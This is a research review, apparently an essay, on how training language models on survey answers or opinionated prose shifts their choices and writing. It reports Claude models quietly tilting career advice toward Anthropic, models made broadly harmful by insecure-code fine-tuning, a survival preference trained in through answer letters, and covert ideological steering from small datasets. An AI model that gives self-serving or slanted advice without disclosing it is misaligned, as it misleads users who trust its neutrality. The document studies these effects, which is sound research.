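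This is a reason not to read too much into choices, but it applies only indirectly to survey training, because these models' preferences were by-products of ordinary training. Zhou and Ackerman also measured the quality of the texts, and a model could write equally good essays for every sponsor while still taking a trained side in them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether preferences predict what a model does. It fitted preferences to models' answers on elicitation questions and used them to predict the final round of economic games. The predictions differed from the models' play most consistently on the model's own payoff.

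Preferences seem more likely to show in what a model recommends than in how hard it works. Slama and others (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a group of friends asked GPT-5.5 to pick one of two weekend activities at random. The model tended to pick activities it had scored highly in a separate conversation, with a correlation of 0.82 between score and selection rate. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model used a coin-flip tool. In an exploratory experiment in the same paper, however, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that preferences can affect effort as well as advice.

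### Advice that takes a side without saying so

Suppose a model trained to favor more spending on education helps the resident write suggestions for her town's one-off federal grant. Its draft could favor education without saying that education deserves more money. It could put repairs to the school roof first. It could warn that a new playground will need upkeep that the grant won't cover, but give no such warning about hiring classroom assistants. It could also leave out that the town has fewer children every year.

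Betley and colleagues found this pattern in career advice from frontier models that they had not trained on choices. In their prompt, a user has an interesting research job and an offer from another company that pays a bit more and includes leading a small team, but is much less interesting. Friends have told the user that, according to research, interest in the work matters more than almost anything. The user asks only for the names of relevant papers with two-sentence summaries. The two employers are drawn from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The reading list shouldn't depend on which companies they are, since that has no bearing on the research findings.

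Anthropic's Claude models favored Anthropic in their summaries. A language model rated each summary from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving), and the ratings were higher when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini had a slight bias against Google.

Claude Fable 5's use of one paper shows how the tilt came about. The paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which is a reason to accept the offer. The model cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed, with an average rating of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. One summary, rated 20, noted that such reshaping has limits, while another, rated 75, stressed the freedom that a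 team leader has. Both summaries are defensible, and a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a tilt.

Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of replies. Claude Fable 5 did so in about 55% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, usually describing it as a possible conflict of interest. A survey-trained model might describe its trained preference accurately when asked, as GPT-4o did for Macbeth, but seldom mention it when giving advice.

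We don't know whether trained choices affect advice in this way, and the closest experiments did not test advice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained Llama-3.1 8B to choose between investments as a person with a given level of risk aversion would. On investments it had not seen, its choices implied a risk aversion of 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001, and 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. They say both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, which doesn't fit the standard errors they report, but the misses are small. The model gave each choice as a single letter. The obvious next step would have been to ask the same model how a retired couple should invest their savings. Buchanan and Foster also leave open whether the preference holds when the model reasons at greater length. Researchers have studied everyday recommendations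 after training on economics prose, but that work concerns the effects of opinionated prose, not of trained choices.

Recommendations can differ from choices, just as essays do. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tracks brand preferences through the ordinary training of three model families. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning changed which brands the model recommended when asked directly, but its picks from a list didn't change in the same way.

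### Testing advice with matched requests

Betley and colleagues compare replies to requests that are identical except for one detail that shouldn't matter. For a model trained toward education spending, a tester could have the resident ask which of two projects to propose, the school roof or the road to the industrial estate. The roof would be cheaper and last longer in one version, and the two projects' figures would be swapped in the other. Advice based only on the figures would favour the school in half of all replies.

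There can be good reasons to prefer a school to a road whatever the figures, so the baseline should be measured on a control copy, not assumed to be 50%. Suppose the control recommends the school in 40% of replies over both versions and the trained copy does so in 70%. Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased replies by assuming that a biased reply always recommends the favoured option and that the rest follow the baseline. Here that gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 50%. Training changes the recommendation in only 30 of every 100 replies, but the estimate also counts 20 biased replies that would have recommended the school anyway. A second copy trained against education spending should recommend the school in fewer than 40% of replies.

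Risks and omissions are harder to count, because a reader of one letter doesn't know what it could have included. The tester can solve this by putting the facts in the request. The resident might paste in the council's notes, which list four drawbacks of each project, and ask for a letter too short to hold them all. A judge then checks which drawbacks appear, which people should agree on more easily than a text's stance. If the control's letters mention on average 1.5 of the four drawbacks on each side, and the trained copy's mention 0.8 for the school and 2.0 for the road, the training has changed what the reader learns even if both copies recommend the road. For requests without notes, the tester could pool every consideration that any copy raises and count how often each copy omits each one.

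The requests should also vary in their distance from the training questions, from school budgets to the grant to, for example, a nephew who is thinking of becoming a teacher. If the lottery results generalize, the effect will fade quickly as the distance grows.

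## What do models learn from answer letters and question formats?

A model trained to answer "A" to a question about education spending, where A supports the spending, may have learned to favour the spending or only to favour A. The training loss falls in the same way in both cases. Asking the model to write to the town council about the spending can reveal the difference, because a preference for A gives it no position to argue.

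### The training signal at the answer position

After "Answer:", the model computes a score z for every token it knows, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

Q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The cross-entropy loss is L = −Σ_v P_v log Q_v. Here P_v is the target for token v, which is zero for everything except the option labels. To see how the loss responds to a single score, write log Q_v as z_v − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Raising z_j slightly changes log Q_v at a rate of 1 − Q_j if v is the same token as j, and at a rate of −Q_j if it isn't. Weighting these rates by the targets, which add up to one, gives the gradient:

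∂L/∂z_j = Q_j − P_j

The gradient for each token's score is the model's probability minus the target probability, and a training step moves the score in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives A ("spend more") a probability of 0.60, B ("don't") 0.30, and all other tokens combined 0.10. If the target is always A, the gradients are −0.40 for A, +0.30 for B and +0.10 for the rest combined, so a training step raises A's score and lowers the others. If the target is a public that favors A by 54 to 46, the gradients are +0.06, −0.16 and +0.10, so the step lowers A's score even though A is the majority's answer.

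The other tokens appear in this calculation only at the answer position, where the loss lowers all their probabilities regardless of meaning. The loss has no term for anything the model might write elsewhere, such as "schools" or "taxpayers" in the third sentence of an essay.

Those words can still change, because the essay and the answer letter come from the same parameters. For a small step of size η, the score of a word k at some point in an essay changes by roughly

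Δz_k ≈ −η Σ_j (Q_j − P_j) (∇z_j · ∇z_k)

where ∇z_j lists how strongly each parameter affects the score of label j after the survey question, and ∇z_k does the same for the word in the essay. If the two scores depend on the same parameters, the product is large and the word's score moves. If they depend on different ones, it hardly moves at all. The original model's internal organisation determines the size of this product, and the loss neither rewards nor penalises it.

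### Two ways to learn the same answers

A model with two parameters illustrates how training on answer letters can teach the wrong rule. Let b be its bias toward the letter A and w its bias toward more education spending. Its probability of answering A is σ(b + w·d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and d is 1 when A stands for more spending and −1 when B does. Both parameters start at zero, and training always targets the option that favours more spending.

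If A always stands for more spending, d is always 1. The gradient is then Q_A − 1 for both b and w, so they rise together. When both reach 2, the model answers A with probability σ(4), or 98%. If a tester then swaps the options, that probability falls to σ(2 − 2), or 50%, so half of the model's apparent support for spending came from the letter. If the letter is easier to learn, b could instead reach 4 while w stays at 0. That model would have the same training loss but would oppose the spending 98% of the time once the options were swapped.

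Shuffling the options removes this ambiguity. A is the target in half the examples and B in the other half, so the updates to b cancel out. The updates to w add up, and only w rises, reaching 4. The model then supports the spending 98% of the time in either order, which requires it to connect each option's content with its label.

Even this model's training doesn't constrain its essays. If a third number, u, sets how far the essays lean toward spending, training leaves u unchanged, because u doesn't appear in the loss and its gradient is zero. If the model instead uses w both to choose and to write, the essays move with the choices. Shuffling can't determine which happens, since both models answer every training question equally well.

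### Damage to other multiple-choice questions

Jo's survey-trained model seems to have learned something about lettered lists in general. Jo tested it on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, each with one correct option, on 57 subjects. Jo took the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer and also measured the entropy of the letter probabilities, which is low when one letter has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across several. After the survey training, accuracy was lower and entropy higher on almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects.

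Jo also trained a copy on *Family Feud*, the game show behind the short-answer training. Its contestants guess how 100 people answered questions like "Besides books, name something people read." This copy became more accurate on MMLU and less uncertain. Jo suggests that training on letters for survey questions confuses the model about letters elsewhere, and that *Family Feud* has more in common with general knowledge than opinion polls do, but calls these explanations inconclusive.

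The model may have learned to spread its probability across the options whenever it sees a lettered list, which would explain the higher entropy. For example, if it goes from 85% on one letter and 5% on each of the others to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, entropy rises from 0.59 to 1.28. But spreading alone would keep the same letter on top and leave accuracy unchanged, so the fall in accuracy means that the top letter also changed on some questions. The model may have lost knowledge, or it may have become worse at connecting what it knows to a letter. Asking the same questions without options would help distinguish the two.

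A larger experiment suggests that opinion training can also damage written answers. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of two groups' opinions and also tested them on general tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.8% to 61.7%, even though its training had used numbers, not letters. On school mathematics problems, which require a written solution, it fell from 49.7% to 39.8%. Qwen3-8B lost about a point on MMLU and none in mathematics. The mixture of opinions made no consistent difference to these scores, so the damage came from the training itself, not from which group's opinions it favoured.

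### Changing the labels at test time

In the same study, Liu and colleagues trained models on prompts that numbered the options and asked for "the answer from 1 to k". They then tested the models with four other prompts. Two changed only the framing, for instance by asking which statement was closer to the model's own view. One replaced the numbers with letters, and one reversed the order of the options.

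The measure was how far the agreement score moved as the training data went from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. New framing changed this range by at most 0.15. Replacing answer numbers with letters reduced it by 0.04 to 0.19 for models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and by 0.31 to 0.60 for models trained further with DPO or GRPO. (The paper refers to three such training paths here, though it trained four.) If agreement with Democrats had ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 with numbers, a reduction of 0.60 would leave a range of 0.30. Both formats test the same opinion, so much of what the further training added must have depended on the numerals.

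When the options were reversed, models usually agreed with Democrats less often the more Democratic answers their training data had contained. Liu and colleagues think the models had learned to prefer particular labels. The models probably memorised a number for each question, since all of these tests used questions that the training had covered in other wordings. A model that had learned to answer 2 to a question about gun laws would still answer 2 after the reversal, when 2 is the other side's answer.

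Some of the label preference also carried over to an unrelated task. In WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two numbered options, the right answer is 1 for 51% of the questions. The opinion-trained models answered 1 on 13% to 95% of them, and two models trained the same way toward opposite groups differed by as much as 65 percentage points. In the religion comparison, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered questions, and the models that leaned evangelical chose 1 less often than their counterparts under every training path. On MMLU, which has lettered options, the models chose each letter about equally often.

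Labels can't fully explain how leanings transfer, because the smaller "student" models picked up some of their teachers' leanings even from written mathematics solutions. Some of the order effect also predates opinion training. Before any further training, the three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. Liu and colleagues found that chat versions of the same models, also without opinion training, changed their answers on 47–51% of questions on average between the reversed prompt and the other four.

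### Training on sentences and testing with letters

Dierking and colleagues avoided several of these problems by training Llama-3.1 on option sentences in both orders. The model couldn't have learned to say A, and preferring whichever action came first wouldn't have helped it. So its success when the test asked for A or B must reflect something about the content of the options.

The answer letters were an awkward measure, though. Before training, the model put 91–95% of its probability on the two letters at the answer position. After supervised fine-tuning, this share stayed high for most of the twelve copies but fell close to zero for the three trained toward deferring to leaders, future rewards and enjoyment, respectively. After RLHF, it was below 40% in most runs. The missing probability probably went to words that could begin an option sentence, since the models had been trained to write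 those sentences.

Nothing in training prevented this, because the loss compares the two option sentences only with each other and doesn't change if both become ten times less likely. The test also compares only the two letters, so a copy that gives A a probability of 0.0008 and B 0.0002 counts as choosing A, just like one that gives them 0.80 and 0.20. When both letters are this unlikely, their ranking may not match what the model would actually write, as happened with chat models whose replies opened with "Sure". Dierking and colleagues mention the lost probability as a caveat to their multiple-choice results. It doesn't affect their ratings of free-form answers.

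### Training on several formats at once

If training on one format teaches a model rules tied to that format, training on several may help. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, using 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice exam collections in English and Chinese. Language models rewrote each question as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, an open question and a reworded multiple-choice question, with three wordings of each.

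They trained GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on different selections of this material. One version was trained on every training question in all four formats. Two were trained on 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. A control was trained only on multiple choice, with as many training examples as the 30% versions. A question counted as solved in a given format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved.

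| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open question | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |
| 30% in four formats, chosen at random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| 30% in four formats, chosen for inconsistent answers | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
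| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |

Scores on each format improved when the training included it. More multiple-choice training gave the best multiple-choice score, but it did not change the open-answer score and slightly lowered the fill-in-the-blank score. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The share solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% after full training, but only to 6.8% after training on multiple choice alone. Gains were much smaller on a separate set of reasoning tasks, where the open-answer score rose from 23.4% to 24.6% with full training and fell to 22.3% with multiple choice alone.

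The control tested only knowledge, so its evidence that choices don't carry over to open answers may not apply to opinions. Its screening would have removed opinion questions, because it kept only questions that had a unique answer and that software could grade. A model may fail an open exam question because it can't recall a fact without seeing it listed, but stating a view on school spending doesn't require that kind of recall. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answer letters that stood for behaviours such as wanting to survive, its open-ended replies changed for most of the behaviours.

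A trainer who adds pro-spending paragraphs to the training data has trained the model's prose directly, so a pro-spending essay no longer shows transfer between formats. To study transfer, the trainer would have to leave one format out, for example by training on multiple choice, true/false and fill in the blank, and then testing open questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues did not do this with their multi-format models, which they trained on all four formats they tested.

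### Four checks for a shortcut

Four changes to the test can show which rule a model has learned. The table assumes one-sided training in favour of education spending, with that option always listed first and labelled A.

| What the model learned | Options reversed | Labels 1 and 2 in place of A and B | Options as sentences, no labels | Options removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say A | Opposes spending | As before training | As before training | As before training |
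| Pick the first option | Opposes spending | Favours spending | Favours spending | As before training |
| Pick the option that favours spending | Favours spending | Favours spending | Favours spending | As before training |
| Favour spending in any format | Favours spending | Favours spending | Favours spending | Favours spending |

Real models mix these rules, so each check will usually shrink the trained effect without removing it, as switching to letters did for Liu and colleagues. The tester should also run every check on the original model, because chat models showed large order effects before any opinion training.

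Results for the two orders should also appear separately, because averaging them, as Dierking and colleagues do, hides a bias toward answering A. A model that always answers A and an undecided model both average 50%, but only the first model's choice depends on the order of the options.

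## Does training on opinionated prose change survey answers?

Developers usually fine-tune assistants on written answers, so it matters whether training a model to write opinions also changes which answers it picks from a list. The best evidence that it does comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, in which Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 question-and-answer pairs.

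### Two hundred answers about economics

For economics, Graham and colleagues prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 questions. One question is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer stresses how much a tax on capital discourages economic activity, and the left-leaning one stresses that wealth and capital income are concentrated at the top. The answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep other topics out.

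Other copies were trained on music or food safety. The music data has 100 short exchanges, with one set of answers that favors country and another that favors hip-hop. The food-safety data has 100 questions with three sets of answers, one accurate, one accurate but in the voice of a wellness magazine, and one pseudoscientific.

To measure how far the training spread, Graham and colleagues asked each copy about topics absent from its training data. GPT-4.1 itself was the judge and scored each reply from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift on a topic is

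Δ = (average score of the fine-tuned copy) − (average score of the original model),

and what they call breadth is the range of topics on which Δ differs significantly from zero.

The copy trained on right-leaning economics prose moved right on all ten political and cultural topics, by 0.13 on cultural taste and up to 0.32 on criminal justice. The left-leaning copy moved left on all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. Answers in eight everyday categories, including holiday planning and food choices, also shifted. In these categories, the copy trained on conservative music tastes moved right by 0.06 to 0.18. Its progressive counterpart moved left by at most 0.07, and in most categories the shift was indistinguishable from zero.

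Data that a company might use had similar effects. Copies trained on 62 business and finance questions, with a right or left slant, shifted about three-quarters as far as the matching economics copies. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions, in the style of a human-resources consultant who emphasises inclusion, moved the model left by 0.15, or 90% of the shift from the left-leaning economics data.

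#### Two kinds of control

As a negative control, Graham and colleagues asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The economics copies' political scores barely changed on these questions, so the judge wasn't scoring everything the copies wrote as political.

The food-safety copies' scores did change on the same 46 questions, which the judge rated from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). The score fell by 0.27 after training on accurate answers and rose by 0.27 after training on the same kind of content in a wellness voice. An opinion about jigsaw puzzles is neither scientific nor unscientific, so the judge was probably reacting to tone. The food-safety results are therefore weaker evidence of a changed outlook than the political ones.

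A negative control also can't show how the training format affects answers about politics. The copy trained on balanced economics answers is a better test because it saw the same questions in the same academic prose as the left- and right-leaning copies. It moved right by an average of 0.05. Graham and colleagues interpret this as balanced economics having right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. A simpler reading is that GPT-4.1 starts slightly left of the middle and balanced data move it toward the middle. Compared with the balanced copy, the right-leaning copy moved 0.15 to the right and the left-leaning copy about 0.25 to the left, so the opinions still had an effect in both directions.

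#### Examples in the prompt

Graham and colleagues also measured how much further fine-tuning moves a model than prompting does. They call this gap amplification, a term used differently in the studies that compare a model's lean with its training data. To measure the effect of prompting, they put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt, told the model to keep the same perspective on all topics, and averaged over five random draws of examples.

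On economics questions held out of training, prompting with examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the ten other topics, left-leaning examples moved the model left by an average of 0.15, compared with 0.20 after fine-tuning, but right-leaning examples moved it right by only 0.01, compared with 0.21. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples in one set of results moved the model left by 0.11, while fine-tuning moved it right by 0.31. The amplification, which is the difference between these two shifts, was therefore 0.42.

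Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting a model with a few examples can preview, using little compute, which direction fine-tuning will move it. This fits the left-leaning results, but a developer who had previewed the right-leaning data this way would have expected almost no change outside economics.

### The same copies choosing from a list

Since the judge and the tested model were the same, the researchers needed a test without a judge. They rewrote the topics as 159 questions, each with a right-wing and a left-wing option. The model answered each question ten times with a letter, and software counted the letters.

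They also gave the copies the Pew questions in OpinionQA and read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. For each party, they measured how close the model's answers were to those of the party's supporters, as 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance, then subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, a lean of +0.047 toward the Democrats.

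The table gives the results for economics. The prose column averages the ten topics. "Assistant" copies learned the same answers reworded in a chatbot's friendly style. Empty cells mark values the paper doesn't report.

| Copy | Shift in prose (positive is left) | Left-wing option chosen | Lean on Pew questions (positive is Democratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | | +0.047 |
| Right, academic | −0.20 | 23% | +0.008 |
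| Balanced, academic | −0.05 | 60% | +0.034 |
| Left, academic | +0.19 | 84% | +0.072 |
| Right, assistant | −0.13 | 27% | −0.002 |
| Balanced, assistant | −0.02 | | +0.046 |
| Left, assistant | +0.16 | 83% | +0.073 |

Training on paragraphs changed which answer letters the model picked. The two academic copies with opposite slants differ by 61 percentage points on the two-option questions, with the balanced copy between them. Graham and colleagues don't report swapping the order of the options, but a general preference for A or B would affect both copies alike, so it couldn't produce the gap.

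The change on real survey questions is in the same direction but much smaller. The right-leaning copy lost most of its Democratic lean because it moved closer to Republicans, from 0.662 to 0.703, while staying as close to Democrats as before. The balanced copy moved closer to both parties, so part of this may be because training generally changed how the model spreads its probability over options. The clearest evidence of a partisan shift comes from the music copies, where the conservative one ended at −0.058 and the progressive one at +0.076. On a 2020 survey about guns, they ended at −0.23 and +0.23, although they were trained on text about songs and artists. On a survey about trust in science, almost no copy leaned toward either party.

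The chatbot style weakened the effect more in prose than in choices. In prose, the gap between the right-leaning and left-leaning copies shrank from 0.40 to 0.29. On the two-option questions, the gap fell only from 61 to 56 points, and on the Pew questions it grew slightly. The style mattered even more for extreme statements. When the researchers asked neutral questions about groups and social issues, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the judge labelled 28% of the right-leaning academic copy's answers extreme, compared with 2% of the assistant version's and none of the original model's. A developer who checked only the assistant copy's prose could miss much of the lean that remained in its choices.

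Training can also shift answers to questions that don't involve opinions. On questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the left-leaning academic copy picked "right" 36% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the original and 49% for the right-leaning copy. Some of the political shift could come from similar word associations, though it's hard to see how these would produce the pattern on Pew's gun questions.

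Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weights model from Google. In prose, the right-leaning copy moved right by 0.04, less than the balanced copy's 0.06, so there is no sign that the right-wing content affected its prose. The result was clearer in the choices, where the original picked the left-wing option 39% of the time, the balanced copy 32%, the right-leaning copy 21% and the left-leaning copy 46%. The copy trained on a snobbish taste for classical music moved right by 12 points in its choices, while its prose barely moved, and if anything to the left. Prose training can evidently change a model's choices more reliably than its prose on the same topics, at least as this judge scores the prose.

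### Training on one political topic

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had already found this spread across topics in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* Starting from Pew's surveys, they had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of under 100 words to each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 question-answer pairs from a single topic, after using GPT-3.5 to remove training questions that touched on the other five.

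GPT-4 then labelled the trained models' answers left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). Both models moved toward the trained side on most topics. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Training Llama-2-7B on 100 left-leaning answers about gender was enough to bring its scores on race and economic inequality close to −1, but training it on 100 right-leaning answers left its score on immigration almost unchanged.

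Chen and colleagues also gave the models the Political Compass Test, scored by the quiz's own algorithm, because the models might have learned partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognised from having written the training data. Left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic they had trained on. Claude 3 Sonnet's classifications of the response text showed similar shifts.

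This is weaker evidence about choosing from a list than readers might expect from the quiz's name, because the responses included enough text for a judge to classify. The prompt for the main test also asked for an answer that reflects a distinct political ideology, so the results show which side the models take when pushed, which may differ from their default stance.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained models toward five positions from the progressive left to the conservative right and tested them on political quizzes and simulated votes on bills. They report that the training made the models express these positions much better. But the training included ranking statements by how well they fit an ideology, so the study can't show whether prose alone would have changed the models' choices.

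### Neutral data move the score too

If fine-tuning on neutral text also shifts a model's political quiz score, a shift after political training is weak evidence that the political content caused it. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested this with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they trained one copy of each model on a political dataset and another on a neutral one. For classification, one copy learned to label news articles as left, right or centre, and the other learned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Other neutral datasets contained mathematics problems, general conversation and summaries of scientific papers.

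The quiz gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Four models, four tasks and two scores make 32 comparisons with the original models for each kind of data. The score changed significantly in 24 of the 32 after political training and in 26 after neutral training. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data doesn't make a difference.

That conclusion is stronger than the counts support, because they show only how often a score moved, not how far or in which direction. After the news task, Gemma's social score was 2.0 points above the original model's, but after the film reviews it was 0.35 below. On the social scale, 12 of the 15 listed direct comparisons between political and neutral copies are significant at the 1% level. But the sign of the difference varies by task, so political data didn't push scores in a consistent direction.

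There was no reason to expect these datasets to change survey answers. Learning to label an article "left" doesn't teach a model to argue for the left, and the other political datasets, such as news summaries, didn't consistently favour one side either. By contrast, Graham and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave every training question an answer with the same slant. The results are compatible if a consistent slant changes a model's survey answers and political content alone has no predictable effect.

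The quiz's format probably explains some of the neutral copies' movement. Each proposition appears in only one form, and Röttger and colleagues found that models tend to agree with quiz propositions but object to them in prose. If training on mathematics makes a model agree a little more often, its score will move even if its opinions haven't changed. Graham and colleagues' two-option questions present both sides, so a tendency to agree doesn't favor either one. Random differences between training runs could also contribute. Kamal and colleagues trained three copies on the scientific summaries with different random seeds, but they report a comparison only of the summaries' quality, not of the political scores.

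The models also differ in size, which evidence suggests matters. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 moved more than Llama-2-7B and that larger models were generally easier to shift. Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 moved further in prose than Gemma-3 12B. A direct way to distinguish between the explanations would be to train separate copies of Kamal and colleagues' models on the right-leaning, balanced and left-leaning economics answers and give each copy the same quiz. If the quiz explains the shifts, the three copies of each model should move by similar amounts in the same direction.

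### Stances set early in training

A control dataset can itself be slanted. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender with 52,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, which they treated as neutral. The slanted answers still shifted Llama-2-7B, although they made up only 2% of the total. But training on Alpaca alone also shifted the model to the left.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o rate the free-form answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with the ratings 92% of the time.

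Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in answers, and the change came quickly. When Llama-3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and got close to its peak in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Bhatia and colleagues rated 72% of the WildChat examples related to their topics as neutral and 67% of the related Alpaca examples as supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, but a developer who used either as a neutral control would be comparing against a model whose answers had also shifted.

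Preference training had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods with two standard preference datasets and describe the effect as minimal. Most of the changes they list are small, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually differed in style but took much the same position.

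To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Using DPO to train the model to prefer the supporting answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points. Reversing the preferences moved it only part of the way toward opposition. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, barely moved it in either case. All of these measurements are of prose, so they show when a written stance forms but not whether the model's survey answers change at the same time.

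The small difference between paired answers may also explain a null result from an informal experiment reported on a web forum. The experimenters used DPO to train copies of a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) on the preferences of raters in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. Each country had about 600 pairs, all from everyday conversations without political topics. The experimenters then compared the copies' answer-letter probabilities with survey results from each country.

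No copy reliably matched its own country better than the others. The American and British copies had an advantage of about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the Chilean and Mexican copies had a disadvantage, and all four confidence intervals included zero. All the copies were closest to American and British opinion, which probably reflects the original model. The experiment would have missed a small effect, particularly for Chile and Mexico, which had fewer survey questions for comparison. It also tested whether training on preferences about ordinary chat transfers national opinions, and those preferences are a much weaker signal than an essay that argues for lower taxes.

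### Comparing the two directions

For political opinions, the evidence that training on prose changes survey choices is stronger than the evidence that training on choices changes prose. Graham and colleagues trained copies of a model on prose with opposite slants, plus a balanced copy, and counted the answer letters each copy chose on Pew questions and on the team's own questions. Weeber and colleagues and Jo tested transfer from choices to prose on political topics, but their tests were too small to settle much.

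Outside politics, the evidence that training on choices changes prose is about as strong as the evidence that training on prose changes choices. Dierking and colleagues' oppositely trained copies finished 70% of the greatest possible distance apart in their prose, and the academic economics copies finished 61% of the greatest possible distance apart in their choices. The economics copies were tested on topics they had never trained on, whereas Dierking and colleagues' copies answered new questions about the same value they had trained on.

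We can't tell from these figures whether one direction is inherently easier, because the amount of training differs so much. Each pass through the economics data covered about 46,000 tokens, by Graham and colleagues' totals, while each pass through Jo's data provided about 1,050 answer letters. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the conservative and progressive music exchanges came to only about 5,000 tokens per pass and moved the Pew answers further than the economics data did. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would train some copies of a model on opinions as answer letters and others on the same opinions as paragraphs, then test every copy in both formats.

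## Why does some narrow training spread widely while other training stays in its format?

Training on 200 economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's opinions on criminal justice, while Jo's training on about 1,050 poll questions did not visibly change a smaller model's prose. The best-studied case of narrow training with wide effects does not involve surveys, but researchers' explanations for it lead to different predictions about trained opinions.

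### Insecure code and number lists

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where a misaligned model is one that acts against the interests of its users or of people generally. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

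Four of the original researchers later co-wrote *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompt evoked a coding task. The 20% is probably somewhat high. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked its eight test questions for producing interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%.

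The 2025 study also trained a model on lists of numbers, the Evil Numbers dataset. The effect there depended on the format of the test question, and Dubiński and colleagues count it as an early case of conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. A list of numbers carries about as little meaning as an answer letter, so Evil Numbers is a closer parallel to survey training than the code is. If the parallel holds, a survey-trained model may show its trained opinion only when a prompt looks like a questionnaire.

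### Inferring a speaker

Text on the internet comes from many kinds of people, and a model predicts the next word better if it picks up what kind of person is writing. Fine-tuning on one kind of answer could therefore strengthen the model's representation of people who would give such answers, including their views on other topics. Graham and colleagues explain their results this way, saying that the model infers a "latent ideological identity" from its training data.

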